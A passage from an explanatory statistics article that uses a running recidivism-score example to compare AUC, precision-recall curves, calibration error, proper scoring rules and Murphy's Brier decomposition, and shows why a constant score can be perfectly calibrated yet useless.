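| 30% | 40% | 340 × 0.3 = 102 | 40 × 0.7 = 28 | 130 |
| 70% | 20% | 60 × 0.7 = 42 | 160 × 0.3 = 48 | 90 |

The weighted average is 98, which equals 1,000 × 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 × (1 − AUC). For the constant score, the same formula gives 210. The constant score is 30% for everyone, so all the weight is on that threshold. Comparing the two AUCs therefore means judging the three-band score under three assumptions about the harm of errors and the constant score under only one. Hand considers this absurd, because the harm of an error does not depend on which tool made it. He compares it to measuring one person in inches and another in centimetres, then comparing the numbers to decide who is taller.

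Hand proposed the *H measure*, which averages the loss over cost ratios, using the same weights for every score. By default, equal costs get the most weight and extreme cost ratios get little. AUC and H can rank real models differently. Hand built two models to predict whether bank customers would be good or bad risks, one from facts such as age and number of children and the other from housing costs and debts. The second had the higher AUC, 0.591 against 0.567, but the lower H, 0.035 against 0.038. These differences are small, and both models are weak.

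Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, replied that AUC is clearly consistent as a measure of ranking, and that Hand's result depends on assuming that people always choose the best threshold for their costs. In practice they may not know it, and the best threshold in one dataset may not be the best in another. Flach and colleagues instead suppose that someone uses the score of a randomly chosen person as the threshold, and that all cost ratios are equally likely. The expected loss is then

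2 × 0.3 × 0.7 × (1 − AUC) + (0.3² + 0.7²) / 2,

which is 0.388 for the three-band score and 0.5 for the constant score. It depends on the score only through its AUC, and the procedure is the same for every score. They also argue that the H measure is a variation on an existing measure, the area under the cost curve, and that its default weights are no less arbitrary than equal ones.

Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013), in *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve*, showed that the objection does not depend on costs. If the threshold is a random person's score, the expected accuracy of the three-band score is 61.2%. They still consider the comparison unfair, because the threshold would be 10%, 30% or 70% for the three-band score but always 30% for the constant score. They accept AUC for screening, where an organisation can check only a fixed share of people but does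 not yet know that share. If every share from 0% to 100% were equally likely, a service would find on average 68.7% of reoffenders with the three-band score and 50% with the constant score. They add that this assumption is rarely realistic.

Both sides agree on the algebra but disagree about whether using a random person's score as the threshold is the same standard for every tool, when it leads to probability thresholds that differ between tools. Anyone who knows roughly which thresholds will apply can avoid the question by comparing the tools at those thresholds.

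### Precision-recall curves and rare outcomes

Another dispute concerns rare outcomes. Suppose the number of people who do not reoffend rises from 700 to 7,000, with the same proportion in each of the three bands as before. The base rate falls to 4.1%. The ROC curve and the AUC do not change, because sensitivity is calculated only among people who reoffend and the false positive rate only among people who do not. But the high band now contains 140 reoffenders and 600 others, so the PPV of a flag falls from 70% to 18.9%.

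For this reason many researchers prefer the *precision-recall curve*, which plots PPV ("precision") against sensitivity ("recall"). The area under it, *AUPRC*, is often calculated as the average PPV, with each band weighted by the share of reoffenders it adds. For the three-band score, AUPRC is 0.54 in the original population and 0.12 in the new one. For the constant score, it equals the base rate, which is 0.30 in the original population and 0.04 in the new one. Saito and Rehmsmeier argued for the precision-recall curve in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (2015), and researchers still recommend it. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) warns that when the outcome is rare, the false positive rate can be low even if there are many false positives, and *VAE-Inf* (2026) calls AUC potentially misleading in such cases.

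Richardson and colleagues think this advice rests on a misunderstanding. They simulated three models of different quality on datasets of 10,000 cases with base rates of 1%, 10% and 50%. Across base rates, each model's AUC stayed the same while its AUPRC changed drastically. At one point on the ROC curve, the PPV was 87% at a 10% base rate and 39% at 1%. They conclude that AUC describes the model alone, while AUPRC describes the model at one particular base rate. They trace the opposite view to a remark in a 2006 paper by Davis and Goadrich, who offered no simulation or calculation to support it.

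*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves that the two measures differ in which ranking errors they emphasise. Suppose a person with the outcome is ranked just below a person without it, and a modeller swaps them. In the running example, this corrects one of 210,000 pairs, so AUROC rises by 1/210,000 wherever the two are in the ranking. AUPRC rises more if they are near the top than if they are lower down.

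McDermott and colleagues warn that optimising for AUPRC can favour groups with higher base rates, whose members tend to have higher scores. They simulated two groups with base rates of 5% and 1% and repeatedly changed the ranking to raise either AUC or AUPRC. Raising AUC improved the ranking in both groups about equally. Raising AUPRC mostly helped the 5% group, and in one version it made the ranking of the 1% group worse. Four real datasets showed the same pattern where the groups' base rates were further apart, but results were mixed where the base rates were similar.

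AUC and AUPRC always agree on which of two models is better if one model's curve is never below the other's, according to *Resolving power* (2023). They can disagree when the curves cross, and then AUPRC favours the model that does better at low false positive rates. For example, the two-band tool has a slightly higher AUPRC than the three-band score (0.546 versus 0.540) but a lower AUC.

Richardson and colleagues suggest a *partial AUC* for people who care only about the highest scores. It covers the ROC curve only up to a chosen false positive rate, such as 10%. They compared an advanced model with a simple one for predicting which parts of an antibody bind to their target. The advanced model scored higher by 0.02 in AUC, 0.09 in AUPRC and 0.07 in partial AUC. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* rejects both AUPRC and partial AUC for medical use.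 It argues that AUPRC ignores the people a model correctly classifies as negative, and that the minimum sensitivity or specificity used to define a partial AUC can correspond to very different thresholds in different populations.

As supporters of precision-recall curves point out, a tool can have a good AUC even when most of its flags are wrong, which matters especially for tools that predict violence. Reporting the PPV at the threshold in use shows directly how often flags are wrong, whereas AUPRC averages PPV over thresholds that may never be used.

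### How the population affects AUC

AUC does not change with the base rate alone, but it changes with the mix of people in the sample. Pencina and D'Agostino note that if age is an important risk factor, the same model can have a much higher AUC in a sample with a wide range of ages than in one with a narrow range.

The same is true of the three-band score. It is calibrated, so its AUC depends only on how many people are in each band. The AUC would be 0.656 if a prison released only the 400 people in the low band and the 400 in the middle band, and 0.817 if it released only the low and high bands. In both cases the tool would be the same and still perfectly calibrated.

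Adding many easy cases to a dataset can also raise the AUC. Suppose an analyst adds 1,000 people who are certain not to reoffend, and the tool gives them a score of 0%. The AUC rises from 0.767 to 0.904, although the tool is no better at ranking the original 1,000 people. The AUPRC stays at 0.54, because the new people score below every reoffender. Richardson and colleagues use this effect to explain why studies that predict where a species lives can get a higher AUC when they extend the map to areas that are obviously unsuitable for the species.

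An AUC of 0.75 in one prison system and 0.70 in another does not show that the first system has the better tool. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* recommends comparing models on the same people rather than on results from different populations. It also states that no particular AUC makes a model useful, because AUC ignores the costs of errors.

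## Why a constant prediction can be perfectly calibrated

The constant score gives all 1,000 people the base rate of 30%. It ranks nobody above anybody else, so its AUC is 0.5, yet it is perfectly calibrated. The proof takes two lines. Let π = P(Y = 1) be the base rate, and let S = π for every person. Then

P(Y = 1 | S = π) = P(Y = 1), because S = π holds for everybody, so the condition excludes no one;

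P(Y = 1) = π, by the definition of π.

Together these give P(Y = 1 | S = π) = π, so the score is calibrated at the only value it takes. The argument doesn't depend on who the people are or what the outcome is, so it holds for any population. No other constant is calibrated. For example, a score of 31% for everybody would predict 310 reoffenders where there are 300.

### Merging groups

If you merge some of the groups in a calibrated score and give everyone in the merged group that group's average score, the result is also calibrated. Merging all the groups produces the constant score.

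Suppose n₁ people have a score of p₁ and n₂ people have a score of p₂. If the score is calibrated, n₁p₁ + n₂p₂ of them have the outcome, so the rate in the merged group is

(n₁p₁ + n₂p₂) / (n₁ + n₂).

This is also the average score of its members. The general proof follows the same steps. Let G be the merged group a person belongs to, and let T = E[S | G] be the average score in that group. Then

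E[Y | G] = E[ E[Y | S] | G ] = E[S | G] = T.

The first equality holds because G depends only on S, so a group's outcome rate is the average of the outcome rates at its scores. The second uses calibration, E[Y | S] = S. If two merged groups have the same average score, pooling them leaves the outcome rate at that average, so P(Y = 1 | T) = T.

The merged group's score has to be an average weighted by the number of people in each band. The middle and high bands together contain 600 people, of whom 260 reoffend, so their merged score is 43.3%. The midpoint of 30% and 70% is 50%, which is too high because the middle band is twice as large as the high band. The original score also has to be calibrated. Merging the low and middle bands of the inflated score gives 800 people a score of 50%, although only 20% of them reoffend.

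Merging the bands of the three-band score step by step gives a ladder of three scores, all with an ECE of 0:

| Score | Low band | Middle band | High band | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three bands | 10% | 30% | 70% | 0.767 |
| Middle and high merged | 10% | 43.3% | 43.3% | 0.690 |
| Everyone merged | 30% | 30% | 30% | 0.5 |

The first merger creates ties in 39,200 pairs where the reoffender was in the high band and the non-reoffender in the middle band, and in 7,200 pairs where the positions were reversed. Because a tie counts as half a correctly ranked pair, the total falls by (39,200 − 7,200) / 2 = 16,000 out of 210,000 pairs, or 0.076. Merging any two neighbouring groups of a calibrated score reduces the total by n₁n₂(p₂ − p₁) / 2 pairs, which is always positive.

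The order of the mergers affects how quickly the score becomes constant. Merging the low and middle bands first gives 800 people a score of 20% and leaves 200 people at 70%. The AUC is again 0.690, because 400 × 400 × 0.2 equals 400 × 200 × 0.4. Merging the low and high bands first produces the constant score in one step, because 180 of those 600 people reoffend, the same 30% rate as in the middle band.

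### The useless forecaster

Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), reports that experienced weather forecasters are on the whole well calibrated, but adds that this alone does not make their forecasts good. A forecaster who gave the long-run frequency of rain as the forecast every day would also be well calibrated.

*On Comparing Probability Forecasters* (DeGroot and Fienberg, 1983) calls such a forecaster "clearly useless" to anyone who already knows that frequency. It also defines an ordering of calibrated forecasters called *refinement*. Forecaster A is at least as refined as forecaster B if someone who hears only A's forecasts could produce forecasts with the same statistical properties as B's, using a random device if necessary. Merging bands is a simple case that needs no random device, since anyone who knows the three-band score can work out the constant score, but not the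 reverse.

The constant forecaster is at the bottom of this ordering, because every calibrated forecaster is at least as refined. A forecaster who says only 0% or 100% and is always right is at the top. DeGroot (1987), in *A Bayesian View of Assessing Uncertainty and Comparing Expert Opinion*, explains that if forecaster A is at least as refined as forecaster B, a person who can consult only one of them should prefer A, whatever the decision. The constant forecaster's prediction is always known in advance, and DeGroot adds that the best among calibrated experts are those whose predictions are hardest to guess.

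Refinement does not rank every pair of calibrated scores. For example, it does not rank the two with an AUC of 0.690. A service that flags everyone above 50% can use the score with values of 20% and 70%, but the score with values of 10% and 43.3% would flag nobody. At a threshold of 15%, only the second score separates people, because the first would flag everyone. The three-band score is at least as refined as both and works at either threshold.

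Later authors use the example of alternating rainy and dry days. In *Predictions as statements and decisions*, Vovk (2018) calls a forecast of 50% every day "well calibrated but rather poor". He says it is poor because it lacks resolution, as it does not distinguish odd days from even ones.

Checking calibration separately on odd and even days would expose this forecaster, but not every constant forecaster. *Calibration: Respice, Adspice, Prospice* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) gives the sequence 0, 0, 1, 1, repeated forever. A 1 occurs on half of the odd days and half of the even days, so a constant forecast of 50% passes both checks. It fails a check on the days that follow two 0s, because all of those days have a 1. An analyst has to suspect a pattern before choosing a check that can find it.

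### Calibration without knowing the base rate

The constant forecaster has to know the base rate, and Dawid describes a simple way to learn it. If it has rained on r of the first n days, the forecast for the next day is (r + 1) / (n + 2). After 300 rainy days in 1,000, the forecast is 30.04%. If the frequency of rain approaches a fixed value, the forecasts approach the same value and are calibrated in the long run, whatever pattern the rain follows.

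This method can fail if the frequency never settles. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) shows that a forecaster can still become calibrated in that case. It treats forecasting as a game against an opponent, Nature, who chooses the weather and may try to make the forecasts miscalibrated.

Any fixed forecasting rule can be made badly calibrated, because an adversary who knows the rule can work out each forecast in advance and make it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%. The observed rate of rain is then 100% after the low forecasts and 0% after the others, so every forecast is off by at least 50 points. Oakes (1985) had made a similar argument with random weather, in which the true chance of rain always differs from the forecast.

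A forecaster who chooses each forecast partly at random can guarantee calibration even if an adversary who knows the method and all past forecasts picks the outcomes, as long as the adversary can't see the current random draw. Gupta and Ramdas (2022) note in *Faster online calibration without randomization* that calibration can no longer be guaranteed if the adversary sees the draw.

Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, gives a short proof. Suppose first that the forecaster knows Nature's strategy, including any random element. She can then work out the chance of rain each day and forecast the nearest of N evenly spaced values. Her error is the average gap between forecast and observed frequency. Rounding adds at most 1/(2N) to it, and chance adds at most ½√(N/T) on average over T days. If T = N³, the second bound is also 1/(2N), so the total error is at most 1/N on average.

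So the forecaster has a good reply to every strategy of Nature. She doesn't know which strategy Nature is using, but John von Neumann's minimax theorem shows that she doesn't need to. In a game with finitely many strategies, a player who has a good reply to each random strategy of the opponent also has a single random strategy that does equally well against all of them. With ten possible forecasts, 1,000 days are enough to guarantee an expected error of at most 10 percentage points, and with a hundred, a million days are enough to guarantee at most 1 point. Hart's proof shows only that such a strategy exists, but others have since constructed simple ones.

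According to Hart, many journals rejected the result without review because editors thought it could not be true, and it was published seven years after the technical report. The result is surprising because the forecaster needs no knowledge of meteorology. Foster and Vohra wrote in 2011 that a calibration test cannot distinguish her from someone who knows the true probabilities. They also describe a theorem by Alvaro Sandroni that extends this to any test that produces a result after a finite number of days and nearly always passes a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. Someone who knows only how such a test works can also pass it.

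The result guarantees only that the record of past forecasts will eventually match what happened, not that the next forecasts will be informative. The forecaster also relies on the outcomes of earlier days, which a meteorologist learns within a day but a parole board learns only after two years. The result is therefore more useful for showing how little a calibration record proves than for building a risk score.

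### In what sense calibration is the weaker demand

Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, divide forecasting into two tasks, sorting cases into groups and labeling each group with a probability. Calibration depends on whether those probabilities are right, and the sorting determines how well the forecast separates cases.

Anyone with outcome data can correct the labels afterwards. If it rained on 40% of the days with a forecast of 70%, they can replace 70% with 40%. The same correction changes the inflated score's 40%, 60% and 90% to 10%, 30% and 70%, which gives the three-band score. The analyst needs only the number of people and the number of outcomes at each score.

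This cannot help the constant score, which has only one group. To raise its AUC above 0.5, someone has to collect facts related to reoffending, such as each person's age or previous convictions.

Relabelling can improve a poor ranking if the groups themselves are informative. If a tool assigned 70% to the low band, 30% to the middle band and 10% to the high band, its AUC would be 0.233. Replacing each value with the observed rate would raise the AUC to 0.767, because the tool had sorted people well but put the labels in the wrong order.

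Calibration is thus the weaker demand in two ways. A score can be calibrated without any information about individuals, and an analyst can recalibrate any score afterwards using only outcomes. However, good discrimination does not guarantee calibration. DeGroot and Fienberg point out that the average of two calibrated forecasters, such as the perfect forecaster and the constant one, can be miscalibrated. In the running example, the average would be 65% for the 300 people who reoffend and 15% for the other 700, which gives an AUC of 1 but an ECE of 0.21.

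Foster and Hart also show that a forecaster can correct the labels as she goes. She announces how often it rained on earlier days when she intended the same forecast, instead of the intended forecast itself. In the long run, this gains as much as a correction made with hindsight, even if the frequencies change over time. Her new forecasts need not be calibrated, but a more complicated, randomized procedure ensures that they are.

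### One confidence level for 40,000 images

The same weakness affects how researchers compare machine learning models. Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, tested it on a widely used image classifier. For each photograph, the model distributes probability over 1,000 possible objects. Its answer is the object with the highest probability, and its confidence is that probability.

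Chidambaram and Ge measured the model's accuracy on 10,000 of 50,000 test photographs, then used that accuracy as its confidence in every answer on the other 40,000. They left the answers unchanged and divided the remaining probability equally among the 999 other objects. They call this method *mean replacement recalibration*.

They compared it with three established methods, also fitted on the 10,000 photographs. Temperature scaling uses a single number to make all the model's probabilities more or less extreme. Histogram binning and isotonic regression map probabilities to observed rates, and both changed some of the model's answers. All figures in the table are multiplied by 100. *Log loss* is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the correct object.

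| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 85.14 | 9.42 | 65.35 | 22.73 |
| Temperature scaling | 85.14 | 2.59 | 56.83 | 21.95 |
| Histogram binning | 82.03 | 5.06 | infinite | 27.17 |
| Isotonic regression | 83.82 | 4.53 | infinite | 24.13 |
| Constant confidence | 85.14 | 0.18 | 144.66 | 27.51 |

The constant has a far better ECE than every real method, and using it does not reduce accuracy. Its ECE is 0.18, and two other calibration measures gave the same value. Because the constant has only one confidence level, its ECE is the gap between that level and the accuracy on the 40,000 photographs. Chance alone would typically produce a gap of up to about 0.4 points, so 0.18 is unremarkable.

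Log loss more than doubles, and you can reproduce the figure by hand. When the model is right, it assigns the correct object a probability of about 0.851, and the loss is 0.161. When it is wrong, it assigns the correct object only 0.149 / 999, or about 0.00015, and the loss is 8.81. The average loss is 0.851 × 0.161 + 0.149 × 8.81, or about 1.45.

About nine tenths of the increase in log loss comes from the photographs the model got wrong. The method removes the difference between confident and doubtful answers, and it also discards the model's second and third choices. The increase in log loss combines both effects, so it overstates the harm from constant confidence alone. To isolate that harm, an analyst could calculate an AUC for the confidence levels, to see whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. A constant confidence gives an AUC of 0.5. Chidambaram and Ge mention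 this check but prefer losses such as log loss and the Brier score, because they use all the predicted probabilities.

They are concerned that many papers report only accuracy and ECE, which cannot reveal the trick. Their examples include well-known studies of training methods, model ensembles, and question-answering language models. They do not dispute these studies' findings, many of which others have confirmed. They ask researchers to also report a loss such as log loss or the Brier score in new work.

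They also give an example of a classifier that is always wrong. Suppose it chooses among 1,000 objects, picks a wrong one every time, assigns that object a probability slightly above 0.1%, and spreads the rest almost evenly over the other 999. Its confidence is about 0.1% and its accuracy is 0, so its ECE is only about 0.1 percentage points. The squared error of the confidence alone is also tiny, but the Brier score over all 1,000 probabilities is close to 1.

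Chidambaram and Ge prove that, for a broad family of losses including log loss and the Brier score, no fully calibrated predictor does worse than the constant base rate. On the ladder, for example, the Brier score rises from 0.162 for three bands to 0.183 for two and 0.210 for the constant.

### Where the constant score fails

The proof assumes that the base rate is known exactly, but in practice someone has to estimate it from earlier cases. With 1,000 cases and a rate of 30%, the standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 1,000), or about 1.4 percentage points. The constant would be wrong by about 1.2 points on average. With 100 cases, the standard error would be about 4.6 points.

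More informative scores are harder to calibrate. If an agency estimates the rates of the three bands from the same 1,000 cases, each estimate uses only 200 or 400 people, and the average error is about 1.7 percentage points. The constant score would therefore usually have a lower ECE than the three-band score on new people, although it is much less useful. In small samples, choosing the tool with the lowest ECE favours tools that make few distinctions between people.

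The base rate also has to stay the same. In the earlier example of a second prison, where 42% reoffended, the constant score was 12 points too low.

The constant also fails when checked within groups that have different rates. It is 20 points too high for the low band and 40 points too low for the high band. Gopalan and Hu describe the same risk for patients with a particular medical history, who may be too few to affect the overall result. Dawid's article gives a general form of this test. A forecaster who believes her own probabilities must expect the average forecast to match the observed frequency on any long series of days she selects without knowing their outcomes. If rain tends to follow rain, the constant forecaster fails this test on days after rain. Predicting each group's own base rate would fix calibration within those groups but would still not distinguish between members of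 the same group.

A missing calibration slope is another warning sign, because a constant score has none. A nearly constant score has an extreme slope. Suppose a tool gives the three bands scores of 29%, 30% and 31%. Its AUC is 0.767 because it ranks the bands correctly, but its ECE is 0.154 and its slope is about 32, which means its scores are far too close together. If the agency rounds all scores to the nearest 10%, everybody gets 30%. The ECE drops to 0, but the scores no longer distinguish people at higher risk.

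### The objection that nobody would use a constant

Probably no agency would pay for a tool that gives everybody the same number, but people often receive a number that is constant within some group. Höltgen discusses the 87% risk of breast cancer that doctors gave the actress Angelina Jolie. The figure presumably came from data on women with a particular genetic mutation. If so, doctors would have given the same figure to every woman with that mutation, and it would be a constant score in a clinic that saw only such women. It could be perfectly calibrated there and still not help the clinic decide whom to see first.

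A constant is also good enough for some purposes. Höltgen observes that calibration is enough to predict how many events will occur, but not which ones. This is all people need if every event matters equally and they do not have to choose between cases. A prison service can estimate how many places it will need for returning prisoners by multiplying 1,000 releases by 30%. The inflated score ranks people much better, but it would nearly double the estimate.

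More seriously, a real tool can be close to a constant without anyone noticing, particularly if the outcome is rare. If 1.6% of people commit a serious offence, a tool that gave everyone 1.6% would have an ECE of 0, and a tool that gave everyone 0% would have an ECE of 1.6 points. An agency that promises predictions within two points of the observed rate, on average, could keep that promise with either tool.

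## Measuring both properties in one number

An agency that chooses a tool by its ECE may get one that gives everyone nearly the same number. If it chooses by AUC, it may get one that estimates everyone's risk at nearly twice its true value. Foster and Hart recommend testing forecasters by their Brier score instead, because a forecaster with no expertise can always make the calibration error small. The Brier score depends on both calibration and discrimination, and simple algebra splits it into a part for each.

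### Proper scoring rules

The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not:

B = (1/N) × Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)².

If a tool gives someone a 70% chance of reoffending and they do, the squared error is 0.09. If they do not, it is 0.49. A lower error is better. Some authors add up the squared errors for every possible outcome, including "does not reoffend", which doubles the value in a yes-or-no case.

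The Brier score rewards honesty. Suppose a forecaster believes that the probability of an event is q but states p. The squared error she should expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

She can change only the first term, and it is zero when p = q. If she believes the probability is 30%, she expects a score of 0.21 if she reports 30%, and 0.25 if she reports 10% or 50%. This measure is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that a forecaster gets her best expected score by reporting the probability she believes. A rule is *strictly* proper if every other report gives a worse expected score.

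Some reasonable-looking measures are not proper, such as the average absolute difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. A forecaster who believes the probability is 30% expects an error of 0.42 from reporting 30% but only 0.30 from reporting 0%, so forecasters judged this way would do best to report only 0% or 100%. Accuracy at a threshold of 50% is proper, but not strictly, because a forecaster who believes 30% expects the same accuracy from reporting any probability below 50%.

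*Log loss*, the average of −ln(p) where p is the probability given to what actually happened, is also strictly proper. It differs from the Brier score mainly in penalizing confident mistakes more heavily. A forecast of 99% for something that does not happen adds 0.98 to the sum of squared errors and 4.6 to the sum of log losses. At 99.99% the figures are 1.00 and 9.2. Log loss has no upper limit, and two recalibration methods in Chidambaram and Ge's test on photographs had infinite log loss because they sometimes gave the correct object a probability of zero.

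### Murphy's decomposition

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three parts. Let wₖ be the share of people in band k, Pₖ their score, oₖ their observed rate and π the base rate. Then

B = Σₖ wₖ(Pₖ − oₖ)² − Σₖ wₖ(oₖ − π)² + π(1 − π).

The first term is *reliability*, the squared form of ECE. A higher value is worse, despite the name, and a calibrated score has a reliability of 0. The second, *resolution*, is larger when the rates in the bands are further from the base rate. The third, *uncertainty*, depends only on the base rate, so no tool can change it.

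Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, gives a much shorter derivation than Murphy's. It compares three forecasts for the same people: the score itself, the score after recalibration to the observed rates, and the constant score. The algebra for the honest forecaster also applies to a band. If people in band k reoffend at rate oₖ and all get the score P, their mean squared error is (P − oₖ)² + oₖ(1 − oₖ).

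- For the score itself, P = Pₖ. Recalibration replaces Pₖ with oₖ and removes the first term, so the fall in the Brier score is the reliability.
- For the constant score, P = π. Moving from the constant to the recalibrated score removes (π − oₖ)² in each band, so the fall in the Brier score is the resolution.
- The Brier score of the constant is π(1 − π), the uncertainty.

In the formula above, the Brier score equals the constant prediction's Brier score, minus the improvement from separating cases into bands, plus the penalty for labeling those bands with the wrong risks.

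For the three-band score, the resolution is 0.4 × 0.2² + 0.4 × 0² + 0.2 × 0.4² = 0.048. The inflated score has the same bands, so it has the same resolution, but its reliability is 0.4 × 0.3² + 0.4 × 0.3² + 0.2 × 0.2² = 0.080. The table also includes the score that merges the middle and high bands into one band at 43.3%.

| Score | AUC | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
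| Constant score | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| Two bands (10%, 43.3%) | 0.690 | 0 | 0.027 | 0.210 | 0.183 |
| Three-band score | 0.767 | 0 | 0.048 | 0.210 | 0.162 |
| Inflated score | 0.767 | 0.080 | 0.048 | 0.210 | 0.242 |

The inflated score has a worse Brier score than the constant despite its much higher AUC, because its miscalibration adds 0.080 and its resolution subtracts only 0.048. It can still be the better choice, since recalibration can remove the 0.080 but cannot give the constant any resolution. The total Brier score is therefore a fair way to compare tools that people will use as they are, but resolution matters more for a tool that can still be recalibrated.

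Log loss gives the same order, with 0.497 for the three-band score, 0.611 for the constant and 0.691 for the inflated score. It also splits into the same three parts, with different formulas. Bröcker's *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) extends the decomposition to every strictly proper scoring rule.

### Estimating the three parts from data

The decomposition is exact for a score that takes only a few values, but many tools give almost everyone a different score. Suppose we add a tiny random amount to each person's constant score, so that no two people share a value. Each band now contains one person, and its observed rate is 0% or 100%. The formula gives a resolution of 0.21, the highest possible, and a reliability of 0.21, the same as the uncertainty. The total is still correct, but the two parts no longer measure discrimination and calibration.

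Analysts usually avoid this by putting similar scores into bins, but then the three parts may not add up to the Brier score. If an analyst puts the middle and high bands of the three-band score into one bin, the parts add up to 0.183, while the actual Brier score is 0.162. Siegert explains that the analyst has in effect decomposed a different forecast, one that gives everybody in the bin its average score. He recommends calculating the parts as differences between the Brier scores of the original, recalibrated and constant forecasts, which always add up. Here, recalibrating by bin would raise the Brier score from 0.162 to 0.183 and make the reliability negative. In that case he advises using the original score as its own recalibrated version, which gives the correct reliability of 0 and resolution of 0.048.

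Analysts often want to know only how much recalibration helped, and they don't need bins for this. If a remapping gives different scores different new values, the groups of people who share a score stay the same, and so do resolution and uncertainty. Any change in the Brier score is then a change in reliability. When an agency corrects the inflated score, its Brier score falls from 0.242 to 0.162, and the difference of 0.080 is the inflated score's reliability term. Gruber and Buettner (2022), in *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond*, use this property to measure improvements in machine learning models. They found that common calibration measures, including ECE, can substantially over- or underestimate the improvement, depending on the size of the test set. Estimates from the Brier score were stable at every size.

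### Skill scores

A Brier score is hard to judge without knowing the base rate. If 1.6% of people commit a serious offence, a tool that predicts a 5% risk for everyone has a Brier score of 0.017, about a tenth of the three-band score's. Yet its prediction is about three times the base rate, and it doesn't distinguish higher-risk people from lower-risk people. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2026) lists the belief that a low Brier score indicates good calibration among five common errors.

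The *Brier skill score* measures the improvement over a reference forecast, usually the constant score:

skill = 1 − B / B(constant) = (resolution − reliability) / uncertainty.

The constant score has a skill of 0, and a perfect forecast has a skill of 1. The three-band score has a skill of 0.048 / 0.21, or 0.23, and the two-band score in the table has 0.13. The inflated score and the tool that gives everyone 5% both have negative skill, at −0.15 and −0.07 respectively.

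The choice of reference affects the skill score, and the base rate is often too easy to beat. Siegert examined forecasts of average European summer temperature made one to three months ahead for 1983 to 2009. Temperatures rose over the period, so a forecaster could do better than the long-run average by starting from the previous summer. With a loss suited to temperatures, the forecasts had an average error of 0.138 degrees, compared with 0.215 for the long-run average and 0.179 for the forecast based on the previous summer. Their skill was about 36% relative to the long-run average and 23% relative to the previous-summer forecast. For a recidivism tool, a comparable reference might be the reoffending rate of people of the same age, since any agency could use it without buying a tool.

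### The AUC of a calibrated score

In general, AUC depends only on the order of the scores, not on their values. If the scores are calibrated, however, their values completely determine the AUC.

Take two people at random, with scores s and s′, where s is the higher. If the score is calibrated, the probability that only the first has the outcome is s(1 − s′), and the probability that only the second has it is s′(1 − s). The difference is s − s′. Averaged over all pairs, the score therefore ranks a pair correctly more often than wrongly by E|S − S′|, the average gap between the scores of two random people. AUC considers only pairs in which exactly one person has the outcome, and these are a share 2π(1 − π) of all pairs. Since AUC is ½ plus half the difference between the shares of correct and wrong rankings,

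AUC = ½ + E|S − S′| / (4π(1 − π)).

For the three-band score, the probability that two random people are in the low and middle bands is 0.32, in the low and high bands 0.16, and in the middle and high bands 0.16. The average gap is 0.32 × 0.2 + 0.16 × 0.6 + 0.16 × 0.4 = 0.224, so the AUC is ½ + 0.224 / 0.84 = 0.767, the same value we got by counting the 210,000 pairs.

*Model Selection with Gini Indices under Auto-Calibration* (Wüthrich, 2022) obtains an equivalent result from the Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality. Treating predicted risks as incomes gives the three-band score a Gini index of 0.224 / (2 × 0.3) = 0.373. The AUC of a calibrated score with Gini index G is ½ + G / (2(1 − π)), so the AUC measures how unequally the score distributes risk. The paper is written for insurers, for whom calibration means that each group of customers paying the same price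 covers its own claims on average.

The average gap is zero only if everyone has the same score, so the constant is the only calibrated score with an AUC of 0.5. A tool that gave people random scores would also have an AUC of 0.5, but it would not be calibrated, because the people it scored at 90% would reoffend at the base rate.

The formula also limits how high AUC can go. Suppose half of a population has the outcome and a tool gives each person their true risk. The best possible AUC and Brier score then depend on how those risks are spread.

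| True risks | Highest AUC | Lowest Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone at 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Evenly from 40% to 60% | 0.567 | 0.247 |
| Evenly from 0% to 100% | 0.833 | 0.167 |
| Half at 10%, half at 90% | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Half at 0%, half at 100% | 1 | 0 |

If risks are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, the average gap between two people is one third, so even predicting everyone's risk exactly gives an AUC of only 0.833. An AUC of 0.75 may be a poor result in one population and close to the limit in another. The same is true of a given Brier score or skill score. The forecasts in every row are as good as possible, yet their skill scores range from 0 to 1. Hoessly uses the cases in the first, third and last rows to argue against comparing Brier scores between populations, even those with the same base rate.

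Wüthrich also proves that, among calibrated scores based on the same facts about people, the true risk given those facts has a higher AUC than any other. Choosing the model with the highest AUC can lead to the wrong model in general, but it is sound if all the candidates are calibrated.

### Sharpness subject to calibration

*Sharpness* is how far a forecaster's probabilities lie from a single middling value, regardless of the outcomes. In 2007 the statisticians Tilmann Gneiting, Fadoua Balabdaoui and Adrian Raftery proposed that forecasters maximise sharpness subject to calibration. For yes-or-no outcomes, one can measure sharpness by the variance of the scores, which is 0 for the constant score and 0.048 for the three-band score. For a calibrated score the variance equals the resolution, so the Brier score is the uncertainty minus the sharpness, and the sharpest calibrated score has the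 lowest Brier score.

Calibration is an essential condition because a forecaster can easily make forecasts sharper by exaggerating. The tool that gives the three bands 2%, 28% and 90% has a variance of 0.104, more than twice that of the three-band score, but the same resolution of 0.048. The extra sharpness only adds 0.011 to the reliability term, which measures calibration error, and so raises the Brier score to 0.173.

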